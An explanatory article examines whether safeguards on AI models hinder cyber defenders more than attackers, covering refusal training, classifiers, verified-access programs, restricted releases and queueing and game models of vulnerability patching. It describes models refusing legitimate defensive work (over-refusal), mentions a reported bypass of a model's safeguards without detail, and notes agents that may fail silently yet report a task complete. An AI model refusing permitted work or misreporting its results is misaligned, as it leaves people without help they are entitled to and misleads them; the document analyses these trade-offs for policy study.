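# Do Safety Limits on AI Models Put Cyber Defenders at a Disadvantage?

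## Why the same safeguard can stop an attacker and a defender

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read program code, find mistakes in it and write software. People who defend computer networks and people who break into them both use the models for this work. The companies that build the strongest models therefore add safeguards to stop them from helping with harmful work. Some security researchers think these safeguards hurt defenders most, because attackers can turn to models that refuse nothing. The developers reply that safeguards keep the best tools away from attackers for long enough to matter.

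Suppose a security analyst finds an unfamiliar program on a company server and suspects it is malware (software written to do harm). She pastes part of it into a chatbot and asks how its persistence mechanism (what keeps malware running after the machine restarts) works. She needs the answer to remove the program and to look for it elsewhere on the network. A criminal who wants to write something similar could ask the same question in the same words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, uses almost exactly this question to show that people with different intentions can make identically worded requests.

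In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a list of what the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model should block. It classed malware reverse engineering (working out what a program does from the program itself) as a benign use that should pass. But the help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October, lists malware analysis as work that the filters may interrupt, and invites professionals to apply for looser limits. Both can be true, because the list describes what the company intends and the help page describes what customers should expect.

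A capability that can be used for both protection and harm is usually called dual use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a joint report by leading AI developers, applies the term to all security work with language models, because anyone who can find a weakness can then exploit it or fix it.

Some requests are more ambiguous than others, though. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four versions of one request. Scanning a private codebase for syntax errors gives an attacker nothing. Scanning it for common security flaws is routine defensive work, but also a small first step in an attack. If the user also asks for an exploit (a working way to use the flaw), the model does the main technical work of an attack. If the user then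 asks the model to find targets and run the exploit against them, little remains for the attacker to do. The middle cases are the hardest to judge, because a defender may need an exploit to prove that a flaw is real or to check that a repair has fixed it.

### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) describes a vulnerability's life as a series of states. A programmer introduces the flaw, usually by accident. Someone discovers it and reports it to the software's maker or the public. The maker releases a patch, a change that removes the flaw. Every organisation that runs the software then has to install the patch. The vulnerability's life ends only when too few exposed machines remain to interest anyone.

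Attackers can exploit a flaw at different points in this sequence. Exploitation can begin as soon as anybody discovers the flaw, and the discoverer may be an attacker who never reports it. A vulnerability that attackers use before a patch exists is called a zero-day, a name that the research organisation RAND traces to the number of days the software's maker has known of the problem. The repair can also lead to exploitation, because attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or from the patch itself, as Anthropic notes.

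Two intervals describe the race between attackers and defenders. Time-to-exploit is the number of days from a patch's release to the first known exploitation, and it is negative if exploitation came first. Time-to-patch is how long an organisation takes to install a patch once it is available.

Most of the recorded damage from a software flaw can come after a fix is available, as happened with phf, a small directory program that came with two web servers. Jennifer Myers disclosed the flaw in February 1996, and advisories with instructions for a fix followed within weeks. In June somebody released a script that automated the exploit, so that people with little skill could use it. Reported intrusions rose steeply in August and continued until November 1998. Arbaugh and colleagues drew these dates from voluntary reports to an incident response centre, which miss many intrusions, but the order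 of events is clear enough.

Language models can help at nearly every stage, but safeguards affect some stages more than others. They most restrict finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, including the exploits that defenders use for testing. Anthropic classifies patch management as benign, and safeguards don't explain why administrators delay installing updates.

### What each kind of safeguard can know

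Refusal training takes place before anyone uses the model. The developer trains it to decline certain requests, such as those for help with stealing passwords. When a request arrives, the model has little besides the conversation to judge it by. The analyst may write that she works for the company whose server she is examining, but an attacker can write that too, and Linder and colleagues conclude that a request alone does not reliably reveal intent. Campbell and colleagues even found more refusals where users declared their authorisation, perhaps because models have learned to associate the claim with trickery.

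Developers can make this layer much stricter. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests measure resistance to attackers, so they don't show how the stricter model treats the analyst.

A classifier is a separate automatic filter that scans requests or answers and blocks some of them. It reads text, as the model does, so it runs into the same problem. Anthropic built the classifiers for Fable 5 around four classes of request:

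- prohibited uses, such as ransomware, which offer attackers far more than defenders;
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits or penetration testing (attempting to break into a system in order to test it);
- low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find;
- benign uses, such as fixing known flaws and reading system logs.

Anthropic says that whether high-risk dual-use work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. A classifier cannot determine either, so on Fable 5 it blocks all such work.

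Fable 5's safeguards also block some requests that Anthropic considers probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through, so fewer harmful requests slip past, but more legitimate ones are blocked because they resemble harmful ones, a problem known as over-refusal. In June 2026, for example, researchers at Amazon reported a way past the safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases, but the company says it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

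Account checks use information from outside the conversation. To join the current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals must show a government identity document and describe their security work. Organisations must also supply their registration details. Users who pass such checks get verified access, which has reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that before widening access, a developer needs confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorised. An identity document mostly settles the first question but does little to settle the other two, because a real security engineer can still use a model against someone else's server.

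Developers also learn from users' behaviour over time. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it judges to be higher risk. Anthropic can warn, slow down or suspend an account, but its *Usage Policy* says that a blocked request does not by itself indicate a violation. This effectively concedes that a block is weak evidence about the person who made the request.

The bluntest safeguard is withholding a model from most people. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of defenders and makers of critical software, through Project Glasswing. With this approach, a developer doesn't have to judge individual requests. It knows a good deal about the users it has selected and treats everyone else alike, so it denies access to both a ransomware gang and a hospital's security team outside the group.

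### The two claims

Critics argue that the friction from safeguards falls on defenders, because attackers can pick any tool, including models without safeguards, while defenders work inside organisations that tend to require the guarded products. Campbell and colleagues argue this most directly. They expect the imbalance to grow as both sides hand work to autonomous agents, because a person can rephrase a refused question or do the job by hand, whereas an agent may fail silently in the middle of an intrusion and report the task as complete. OpenAI accepts part of the argument. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), it acknowledged that "find vulnerabilities in my code" can precede a patch or an attack, and that restrictions have "historically created friction for good-faith work".

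Supporters of safeguards point to how capable the best models are. In June 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as more effective at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Unrestricted use of such a model would give an attacker abilities that no existing tool offers, so supporters argue that even an imperfect barrier is worth having if it makes misuse slow and difficult while software makers repair their products. They accept that safeguards can also hinder defenders. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that no system could guarantee complete prevention of misuse without severe effects on defensive work. The main supporters are the companies that sell the models, so their admissions that safeguards can hinder defenders are more persuasive than their praise of their own safeguards.

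### What would count as losing ground

Every refusal of legitimate work hinders defenders, but safeguards put them at a disadvantage only if, over some stated period, attackers break into more systems or do more damage than they would have without the safeguards.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without safeguards an attacker has a working exploit on day 15 and a company installs the patch on day 20, which leaves five days of exposure. Safeguards then delay the patch by three days, to day 23. If the attacker relied on the safeguarded model and now needs until day 30, there is no exposure, and the defenders are better off even though their complaint about the filters is justified. If the attacker has an equally good model without safeguards, the exploit is still ready on day 15 and the exposure grows to eight days.

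Much of the public argument runs together three comparisons that this example keeps apart.

**The same model with and without safeguards.** A guarded model is one that the developer offers with its cybersecurity safeguards switched on. Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 helps show the effect of safeguards, because Anthropic built both on the same underlying model and lifted safeguards in some areas for Mythos. OpenAI published a similar comparison for GPT-5.5. It requested a demonstration of a published vulnerability, which a defender can use to check a repair. The system blocked the request or offered safer help under default access, such as a scanner for affected versions, but produced the demonstration under verified access. These comparisons measure what a user loses to safeguards, such as the three days in the example, but they don't cover attackers.

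The gap between a guarded frontier model and the attacker's best alternative limits how much a safeguard can slow the attacker down. That alternative is the best unrestricted model, meaning one that its user can run with no effective cybersecurity safeguards. Often it will be an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines.

In the June episode, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report. For those flaws, the safeguard denied attackers very little. This doesn't show that weaker models match the frontier on difficult targets, and Anthropic was at the time explaining why its own model was safe to restore. Under its rules, Anthropic aims to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available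 models cannot find, and sees a benefit in allowing the rest, so the case for blocking any given task weakens as rival models improve.

Only a comparison of **a world with safeguards and a world without them** answers the policy question. The other two comparisons help by providing an estimate of the delay to defenders and an upper limit on the delay to attackers. The analyst's model refuses and the criminal's does not, but if developers removed the safeguards, the criminal would get the analyst's stronger model as well.

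How much a safeguard hinders attackers depends on what other options they have. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical study of release policies, points out that an open release narrows the gap between rich and poor actors but raises the total capability in circulation, so the effects of releasing or withholding a model have to be compared separately for each actor. A state agency may be able to steal a model or find a foreign substitute, while an opportunist with few resources may have no other route to the same capability. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers' risk thresholds concentrate on help for low-skilled attackers and generally do not address highly skilled, well-resourced groups.

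It is also unclear what "a world without safeguards" would look like. Anthropic had made the general release of Mythos-level capabilities conditional on safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. Without them, the company might have released the unguarded model to everyone, or it might have kept the model within the selected group. In the second case, the analyst would not have access to Fable 5 at all.

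## Models of discovery and repair: when finding more flaws helps

A safeguard that slows a defender's search for vulnerabilities does harm only if finding them sooner would have made someone safer. Most security professionals assume that it would, but researchers have argued about it for more than twenty years. Finding a flaw leads to a patch, which can help attackers target the many machines that don't have it yet. Whether finding the flaw makes people safer overall depends on how many flaws the software contains, how likely an attacker is to find the same one, and how quickly people install the patch.

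### Few flaws or many

Rescorla's 2004 workshop paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, compares two ways a flaw can be discovered. In the first, a well-meaning researcher finds it and the maker announces it along with a patch. Attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement and break into machines that have not yet been patched. In the second, an attacker finds the flaw first and exploits it privately until somebody notices, and then the same public phase follows. The second is worse because it adds the damage from the private phase to all the damage of the first.

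However, a researcher who keeps quiet may also get a third result: nobody else ever finds the flaw, and it does no damage. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected damage only if

p × (private damage + public damage) > public damage

where p is the probability that an attacker finds the flaw independently. Suppose the private phase does a quarter as much damage as the public one. Then p has to be above 0.8 before disclosure pays.

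If software contains a great many flaws and people find them in no particular order, p is small. Rescorla used a US government index of published vulnerabilities to test whether the supply of flaws was shrinking. He examined four operating system releases, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no reliable decline in the discovery rate as they aged. When he grouped 1,391 flaws by the year in which programmers had introduced them, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. His estimate most favourable to flaw-finding was a half-life of about two and a half years for flaws, but the data were also consistent with no depletion. He suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to educating users and responding to flaws better. He also noted that faster patching would make disclosure more attractive by reducing the public damage.

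Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), replied that the index sometimes omitted older affected versions, which made old flaws look new. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system with a complete public record of changes to its code, and traced 140 flaws to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already present in the first version they studied, from May 1998. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study to 28 in the second. Their best-fitting statistical model estimated that 67.6 per cent of the old flaws had been found, which implies that about 40 remained.

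This is better evidence than Rescorla's, but it comes from a single system whose developers were unusually careful about security. Nobody recorded how hard people were searching, so part of the decline could reflect waning interest. The decline was also slow, and half of the reported old flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found.

Programmers also keep adding new flaws. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (danakj, 2024), a post to a Chromium browser project mailing list, quotes a large study of open-source software that found no evidence of a significant fall in new vulnerabilities over time. Flaws can therefore become scarce in an old release without becoming scarce in the product as a whole.

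### How often two people find the same flaw

The probability p is hard to measure because people who keep flaws secret rarely let anyone count them. Ablon and Bogart had access to one such collection for their RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). It held more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, of which 40 per cent were still unknown to the public, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). After a flaw was found, building a working exploit took a median of 22 days.

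Ablon and Bogart found that the flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, though a quarter stayed secret for less than 1.51 years and another quarter for more than 9.5. Outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent of a given stockpile within a year. If that rate held steady, they would find about 44 per cent of the flaws within ten years, far below the 0.8 that the example above requires.

In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the zero-day supplier Exodus, gave figures lower than these, putting the average shelf life closer to one year and the maximum at three. He also said that patching and disclosure had become much more common in the preceding five years or so, which would make an average going back to 2002 too long to describe exploits in 2017.

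In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 2,600 reported flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted how often two different parties had reported the same one. The overall figure was 12.7 per cent, with 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android. Their first version, three months earlier, had given higher figures, which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported as 15 to 20 per cent. Herr and his colleagues revised them after discovering that many of the supposed duplicates in Chrome came from Google's automated testing or from one person reporting twice.

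The RAND and Harvard figures conflict less than they appear to, because Ablon and Bogart tracked flaws that someone had chosen to keep secret, while Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people were finding and reporting. A flaw worth keeping secret for years is probably one that few others would find.

Rediscoveries also cluster in time. For Chrome and Android, Herr and colleagues found that more than 60 per cent came within a month of the first disclosure. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years before Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently within days of each other. This is a problem for Rescorla's argument, which assumes that people find flaws in random order. He recognised that if everyone found flaws in the same order, someone else would soon find any flaw that a researcher kept quiet about. When a mailing-list correspondent told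 him in June 2004 that other people did tend to find the same bugs, Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study.

Language models could raise p. If attackers and defenders search the same code with similar models, they may well find similar flaws, as several models did in the June 2026 episode with Fable 5. All the rediscovery figures above predate such models. If p has risen, leaving a flaw unfound protects people less than it used to, and a safeguard that stops a defender from finding it does more harm.

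### When both sides search harder

AI may increase attackers' and defenders' efforts at the same time. In Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's model of attacks through software flaws, growing investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later (*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, 2019).

More searching by both sides can make things worse for the defender before it makes them better. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side has the same chance of finding any given flaw, and the defender repairs everything it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed. If each side finds 10 per cent, the attacker has about nine usable flaws (10 per cent of the 90 that the defender missed). At 50 per cent it has about 25. At 90 per cent it is back to about nine, because the defender has missed only ten. Nobody knows where in this range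 most software falls.

The later, safer part of the curve exists only if the stock of flaws is finite and repairs last. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, proved a version of this for attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts. They assume that testers have at least some fixed chance, ε, of finding each remaining weakness in every round of testing, that a repair follows by the next round, and that later updates never undo it. If there are N weaknesses at the start, the probability that any remain after t rounds is at most

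N × (1 − ε)^t

With 100 weaknesses and a 5 per cent chance of finding each one per round, 153 rounds are enough for 95 per cent confidence that none remain. Halving that chance roughly doubles the number of rounds needed, so a safeguard that hinders testers can considerably delay the removal of all the weaknesses without preventing it.

The guarantee weakens if the system keeps growing. Testers eventually deal with each weakness, but they may never have dealt with all of them at once, and an attacker needs only one that is still open.

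### Flaws waiting in a queue

In Majumdar and Chavan's theorem, the defender has unlimited capacity for repair. Real teams have limited hours to check each report and to write, test and install a fix. Several papers from 2026 therefore use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, and treat each flaw as a customer waiting for service.

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, gives the simplest version:

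change in backlog = flaws found − flaws repaired

He counts only findings that need action. A team cannot repair more flaws than it has capacity for, or more than are waiting. In the long run, the backlog stays under control only if the average number of flaws found is below the average repair capacity. Finding more flaws leads to more repairs only up to that capacity, and any extra flaws wait.

Suppose a team finds 10 flaws a week and can repair 12 (these numbers are invented). Flaws arrive irregularly and some take longer to repair, so a few are usually open. Under the standard assumptions of queueing theory, five are open on average, and each stays open for about half a week. If a new AI tool then helps the team find 30 flaws a week, but it can still repair only 12, the backlog grows by 18 a week and passes 900 within a year.

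Refusals can reduce either number. The table compares a safeguard that reduces the number of flaws the team finds by a tenth with one that reduces its repair capacity by an eighth, from 12 to 10.5.

| Situation | Found per week | Repair capacity per week | Repaired per week | Backlog |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Spare capacity | 10 | 12 | 10 | about 5 open |
| Spare capacity, discovery refused | 9 | 12 | 9 | about 3 open |
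| Spare capacity, repair refused | 10 | 10.5 | 10 | about 20 open |
| Overload | 30 | 12 | 12 | grows by 18 a week |
| Overload, discovery refused | 27 | 12 | 12 | grows by 15 a week |
| Overload, repair refused | 30 | 10.5 | 10.5 | grows by 19.5 a week |

Slower discovery changes little for the overloaded team. Its list grows more slowly, but it still repairs 12 flaws a week, and the three it no longer finds remain in the software. Losing repair capacity, however, reduces repairs by 1.5 a week, or 78 a year.

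The team with spare capacity, by contrast, would have repaired each flaw it fails to find, so refusing to help with discovery does real harm, and the shorter backlog is misleading. Refusing to help with repair also does harm. The team still keeps up, but it has so little slack left that each flaw stays open for about two weeks instead of half a week.

How long an overload lasts depends on how many flaws there are. Faghani distinguishes a temporary shock, in which AI finds a large stock of old flaws, from the permanent flow of new ones that programmers introduce. Suppose there are 1,000 old flaws and nobody adds any. If the team finds 30 a week, it finds them all in 33 weeks and finishes repairing them after 83. If refusals cut discovery to 27 a week, the search takes 37 weeks, but repairs still finish after 83. If refusals cut repair capacity to 10.5 a week, repairs finish after 95.

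The example ignores differences in severity between flaws and the team's ability to sort them, both of which could change the result. An overloaded team would set aside a dozen minor repairs to fix one flaw that let attackers take over its main server, so more discovery can help even that team if it can tell which findings are urgent. Faghani expects sorting to get worse under pressure, however, and in his equations its quality falls as findings exceed the team's capacity to assess them.

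Refusals can affect both discovery and repair. A rule against writing exploits can also slow patch testing, and the stricter classifier on Fable 5 caught more of the routine debugging that repair involves.

Faghani also simulated a network of 260 connected systems, in which a break-in at one could spread to others. With discovery at eight times its normal rate, the risk score was 0.657 when repair capacity was doubled, 0.828 when the connections between systems were weakened, and 0.623 when both were done. Doubling repair capacity therefore lowered the score more than weakening the connections did, although Faghani suggests in his abstract that weakening them can reduce the spread of break-ins more than faster repair alone. The data are entirely synthetic, and a different network could give a different order.

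### Putting attackers into the queue

A flaw can also leave the queue because an attacker exploits it. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, treat every open flaw as a race between a patch and an exploit:

open flaws next period = open flaws now + new flaws − flaws patched − flaws exploited

The total cannot fall below zero. For simplicity, the model counts a flaw as gone after its first exploitation, although in reality attackers can use it again. In the illustrative version, the defender patches at a fixed rate however large the backlog grows, while exploitation rises in proportion to the number of open flaws.

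The paper then adds AI as a multiplier. Without AI, five new flaws arrive per unit of time, the defender can patch 2.5, and attackers exploit 2.06. When AI speeds up arrivals, attacks and patching fourfold, exploitation also rises fourfold, to 8.24. When it speeds up only arrivals and attacks, exploitation rises to 13.23. The increase under equal AI use is proportional in this example, though the paper's introduction describes it as more than proportional.

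The printed exploitation levels look too low. If five flaws arrive and the defender patches at most 2.5, attackers must exploit at least 2.5, or the backlog would grow indefinitely. The same calculation gives a minimum of 10 when both sides use AI and 17.5 when only attackers do, so the order of the three cases does not change.

In the model, equal AI adoption can therefore raise breach rates even though attackers win the same share of races as before, because four times as many flaws enter the race each week. That assumption is reasonable if AI makes people write flawed software four times as fast. If AI only speeds up the discovery of a fixed stock of old flaws, the same breaches happen sooner and then run out.

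Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, reach a harsher result by letting one attacker attract others, as happens when news of an exploit spreads. In their model the defender first has to discover a flaw and then has to patch it, and the number of attackers grows exponentially in the meantime. The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if two conditions hold:

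discovery rate > attacker growth rate

patching capacity − arrival rate of new flaws > attacker growth rate

In the baseline, attackers grow at 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25 and spare patching capacity is 0.20. Both conditions hold, and attackers exploit a flaw 34 times on average before it is patched. Doubling the AI capabilities of both sides raises spare patching capacity to 1.20, but discovery reaches only 0.50 while attacker growth reaches 0.55, and the expected number of exploits becomes infinite. The average has no limit because a few flaws stay open for a very long time and attract many attackers, not because attackers exploit every flaw without end.

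Discovery is the bottleneck here, unlike in the backlog example, because the two models count different things as arrivals. The backlog example counts flaws when they are discovered, so faster discovery adds work to the queue. Cosandal and colleagues count flaws when they are created. They assume that programmers create flaws at a fixed rate and that defenders eventually find all of them, so faster discovery shortens each flaw's life without adding to the long-run workload. Their model describes a team that has already worked through its old flaws, while the backlog example describes one that has just started on them. For a defender with a fixed budget, Cosandal and colleagues prove that the best plan is to provide enough patching capacity to match new arrivals, then split the remaining budget equally between discovery and extra patching.

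The infinite result depends heavily on one assumption, however. Attackers in the model leave after exploiting a flaw, and the speed at which they do so stays constant while AI doubles the rate at which new attackers arrive. If AI also doubled the speed of exploitation, attacker growth would be 0.30 instead of 0.55. Both conditions would hold, and the paper's formula would give about 6.6 exploits per flaw, far fewer than the original 34. In another version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, and the average is no longer infinite. The paper does establish that equal improvements can change the balance, but which side gains depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

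### What anyone has measured

Researchers have measured the defenders' half of these models fairly well. Yun and colleagues fitted their queue to 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects and closely reproduced the changing size of the backlog. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026) applies similar methods to open-source data and a private logistics company's records. It estimates staffing and workload with 91 to 96 per cent accuracy from little more than the dates on which problems appeared and staff resolved them. A company could use its own records to learn whether it is closer to the team with spare capacity or to the overloaded one.

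Repair times in the data also vary widely, and some flaws stay open far longer than average. This conflicts with the attacker model of Cosandal and colleagues, which assumes that very long delays are rare. If delays are as uneven as Yun and colleagues found, any steady exponential growth in attackers would make the expected number of exploits infinite, however short the average repair time, so real attackers probably do not keep multiplying for as long as a flaw stays open.

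In the queue models, the attackers' half is mostly assumption. Etcibasi and colleagues state that their data contain no information about exploitation. Yun and colleagues used open-source records of discovery and repair dates, which cannot validate an exploit rate. The AI multipliers were chosen to illustrate the equations. None of the queue models includes a safeguard, so they provide no estimate of how much one slows attackers or defenders.

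The drop in repair capacity from 12 to 10.5 is also invented. A real figure would require knowing how much of a team's repair work goes through a guarded model, how often the model refuses that work, and how long staff take to finish the refused work another way.

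## Models of restricted release: whom does withholding delay?

The queue models set the speeds of attackers and defenders directly. A developer influences both by deciding who may use a new AI model and when. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers first (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*).

Two papers from July 2026 model the decision to restrict release. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* compares how long attackers and defenders take to find a substitute for a model they cannot get. *The Oracle's Gambit*, by Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, treats the developer, the defender and the attacker as players in a game and works out when the developer should release the model.

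### The race to find a substitute

Commey considers a developer that restricts a model to a few chosen users. This leaves out sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and the many defenders the developer did not choose. Either group may eventually get access to a model good enough for the task by stealing the restricted model, training a copy on its answers, buying access through an intermediary, or waiting for a rival to release something similar.

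The paper assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, so its chance of finding one next month is the same however long it has been looking. The wait then follows an exponential distribution, with an average of 1/λ years if the rate is λ per year. Commey writes λ_S for the sophisticated attackers' rate and λ_D for the defenders' rate. The paper also assumes that the two searches are independent.

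To compare the groups, Commey adds up the time that each one has a substitute, giving less weight to time further in the future. The discount rate ρ sets how quickly that weight falls. A group that finds a substitute at time T has it from then on, which is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaging this over all the possible values of T gives

discounted access = (1/ρ) × λ/(λ + ρ)

The fraction λ/(λ + ρ) rises with λ, so the group with the higher rate gets more access. If the developer had released the model to everyone at the start, both groups would have had the maximum, 1/ρ. Restriction therefore gives sophisticated attackers an access advantage exactly when λ_S > λ_D, that is, when they find substitutes faster than the excluded defenders do. Commey calls this access inversion.

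In the paper's illustrative example, attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, defenders take 1.43, and the discount rate ρ is 0.35. Immediate release would give each group 2.86 discounted years of access. Restriction reduces this to 2.09 for attackers and 1.90 for defenders, so it delays both groups, but defenders lose more access. Attackers are faster only on average, and at these rates defenders would still find a substitute first about 42 per cent of the time.

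Nobody has measured either rate. Attackers can get models in some ways that most defenders would not use, such as theft, and their effort depends on what they expect to gain. But an open-weight model becomes available to everyone on the same day, so it creates an imbalance only if defenders adopt it more slowly, for instance because their employers require approved products. If defenders are faster, the result reverses. In one of Commey's examples, attackers need five years on average to get access and defenders need eight months. A year later, releasing the model adds 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers as to the defenders.

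### Attackers who would not look for a substitute

Access inversion concerns attackers with the means to get round a restriction. Commey treats opportunistic attackers, who mostly lack those means, separately.

Immediate release raises each group's chance of having the capability a year later, but by different amounts. At the rates in the illustrative example, sophisticated attackers would, without release, have a 61 per cent chance of holding a substitute by then, so release adds 39 percentage points. It adds 50 points for the excluded defenders and nearly 100 for opportunists who would never have found a substitute.

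Restriction can therefore favour sophisticated attackers over defenders and still reduce total harm, if opportunists are numerous and damaging enough. Commey tested this under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, comparing four policies: permanent restriction, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost none. When opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, permanent restriction was the best policy in 2.5 per cent of combinations. In the highest quarter, it was best in 38.2 per cent. The speed of sophisticated attackers had a smaller effect, with permanent restriction best in 25.3 per cent of combinations in the slowest quarter and 12.9 per cent in the fastest.

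The paper also examines when safeguards on an open-weight model are worth having, given that a skilled user can remove them. It assumes that sophisticated attackers lose nothing by doing so, which means safeguards help only by deterring opportunists and do harm by hindering defenders. In Commey's illustrative figures, safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and reduce the protection defenders would get from the AI model by 13 per cent. Putting the other illustrative values into the simplest version of the paper's model, and assuming that one unit of defensive capability prevents one unit of harm, gives a break-even point of about 25 per cent. If safeguards reduced defenders' protection by more than that, the AI model would be better without them. This threshold is only as reliable as the invented values behind it, but the calculation shows that a safeguard can be worth keeping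 even if it is easy to remove and hinders defenders.

### When a head start is long enough

A defender-first window is a period in which selected defenders have a model before the public does. It gives them a head start only if they have protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes.

Commey writes T_P for the time that selected defenders take to deploy protection, T_S for the time that attackers take to find a substitute, and τ for the length of the window. The condition is

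T_P < min(T_S, τ)

If deployment also happens at a constant rate, μ, and is independent of the attackers' search, the probability of meeting this condition is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders would beat attackers in a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

If attackers need six months on average and the window lasts three, then λ_S is 1/6 per month and τ is 3 months. Defenders who need one month on average have μ = 1, which gives 0.857 × 0.970, or about 83 per cent. Defenders who need four months have μ = 1/4, which gives 0.600 × 0.713, or about 43 per cent. The table adds longer windows and faster attackers.

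| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | 3-month window | 6-month window | No time limit |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 month | 6 months | 83% | 86% | 86% |
| 4 months | 6 months | 43% | 55% | 60% |
| 1 month | 3 months | 74% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 months | 3 months | 35% | 42% | 43% |

A longer window does little for fast defenders, who have usually either finished or been beaten by attackers before the extra time begins. It helps slow defenders more, but speeding up their deployment would help them most. In an extreme case from the paper, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. With a one-year window, these defenders succeed only 11 per cent of the time, and an endless window would not improve their odds.

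These figures assume constant rates, which gives attackers a 39 per cent chance of finding a substitute in the first three months. That assumption is reasonable for theft, which could happen at any time. It fits open-weight models less well, because they have trailed the best closed models by a fairly steady interval. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the lag on cybersecurity tasks at four to seven months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven. If attackers always needed exactly six months, the fast defenders would finish within the three-month window 95 per cent of the time and the slow ones 53 per cent, and extending the window beyond six months would achieve nothing. Commey also warns that the gap between release dates is not the same as the time a particular attacker needs to get a model working.

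The formula describes one typical deployment, so 83 per cent is not the share of the world's computers that would be safe. A window could succeed for every selected company without helping a hospital that uses none of their software. Commey represents coverage with a separate number. In the illustrative example, selected defenders have about half the reach of an open release.

### A game between developer, defender and attacker

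*The Oracle's Gambit* models in more detail what happens after the developer decides. It uses a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the others respond. The developer moves first and chooses how many weeks to withhold a new model from attackers. Defenders get it immediately, while attackers keep using the previous generation until the delay ends. The developer can also release the model to everyone at once or withhold it from both sides.

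The defender and the attacker then compete over one to three vulnerabilities for 48 weeks, each taking one action per week. The defender has to detect a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to detect the flaw and write an exploit, or can wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Shipping always succeeds, but the chance of success for every other action depends on the player's AI model. Once the attacker has an exploit, the attacker can do damage every week, but the damage shrinks as users install the patch. Landolt and colleagues assume that installation takes nine weeks, based on an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw.

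They solve the game backwards from the final week, which gives the best strategy for each side under every possible window. The developer then picks the window with the highest payoff:

developer's payoff = defender's welfare − cost of delay per week × weeks withheld from attackers

The defender's welfare is a negative number made up of the damage it suffers and the cost of using AI.

The defender's extra steps matter because AI does not speed all of them up. Suppose that every step involving AI takes four weeks. The attacker has an exploit after eight weeks. The defender needs 22 weeks: twelve to detect, patch and test, one to ship, and nine more for users to install the patch. If a better model halves the time for each AI step, the attacker's total falls by half, to four weeks, while the defender's falls by only about a quarter, to 16.

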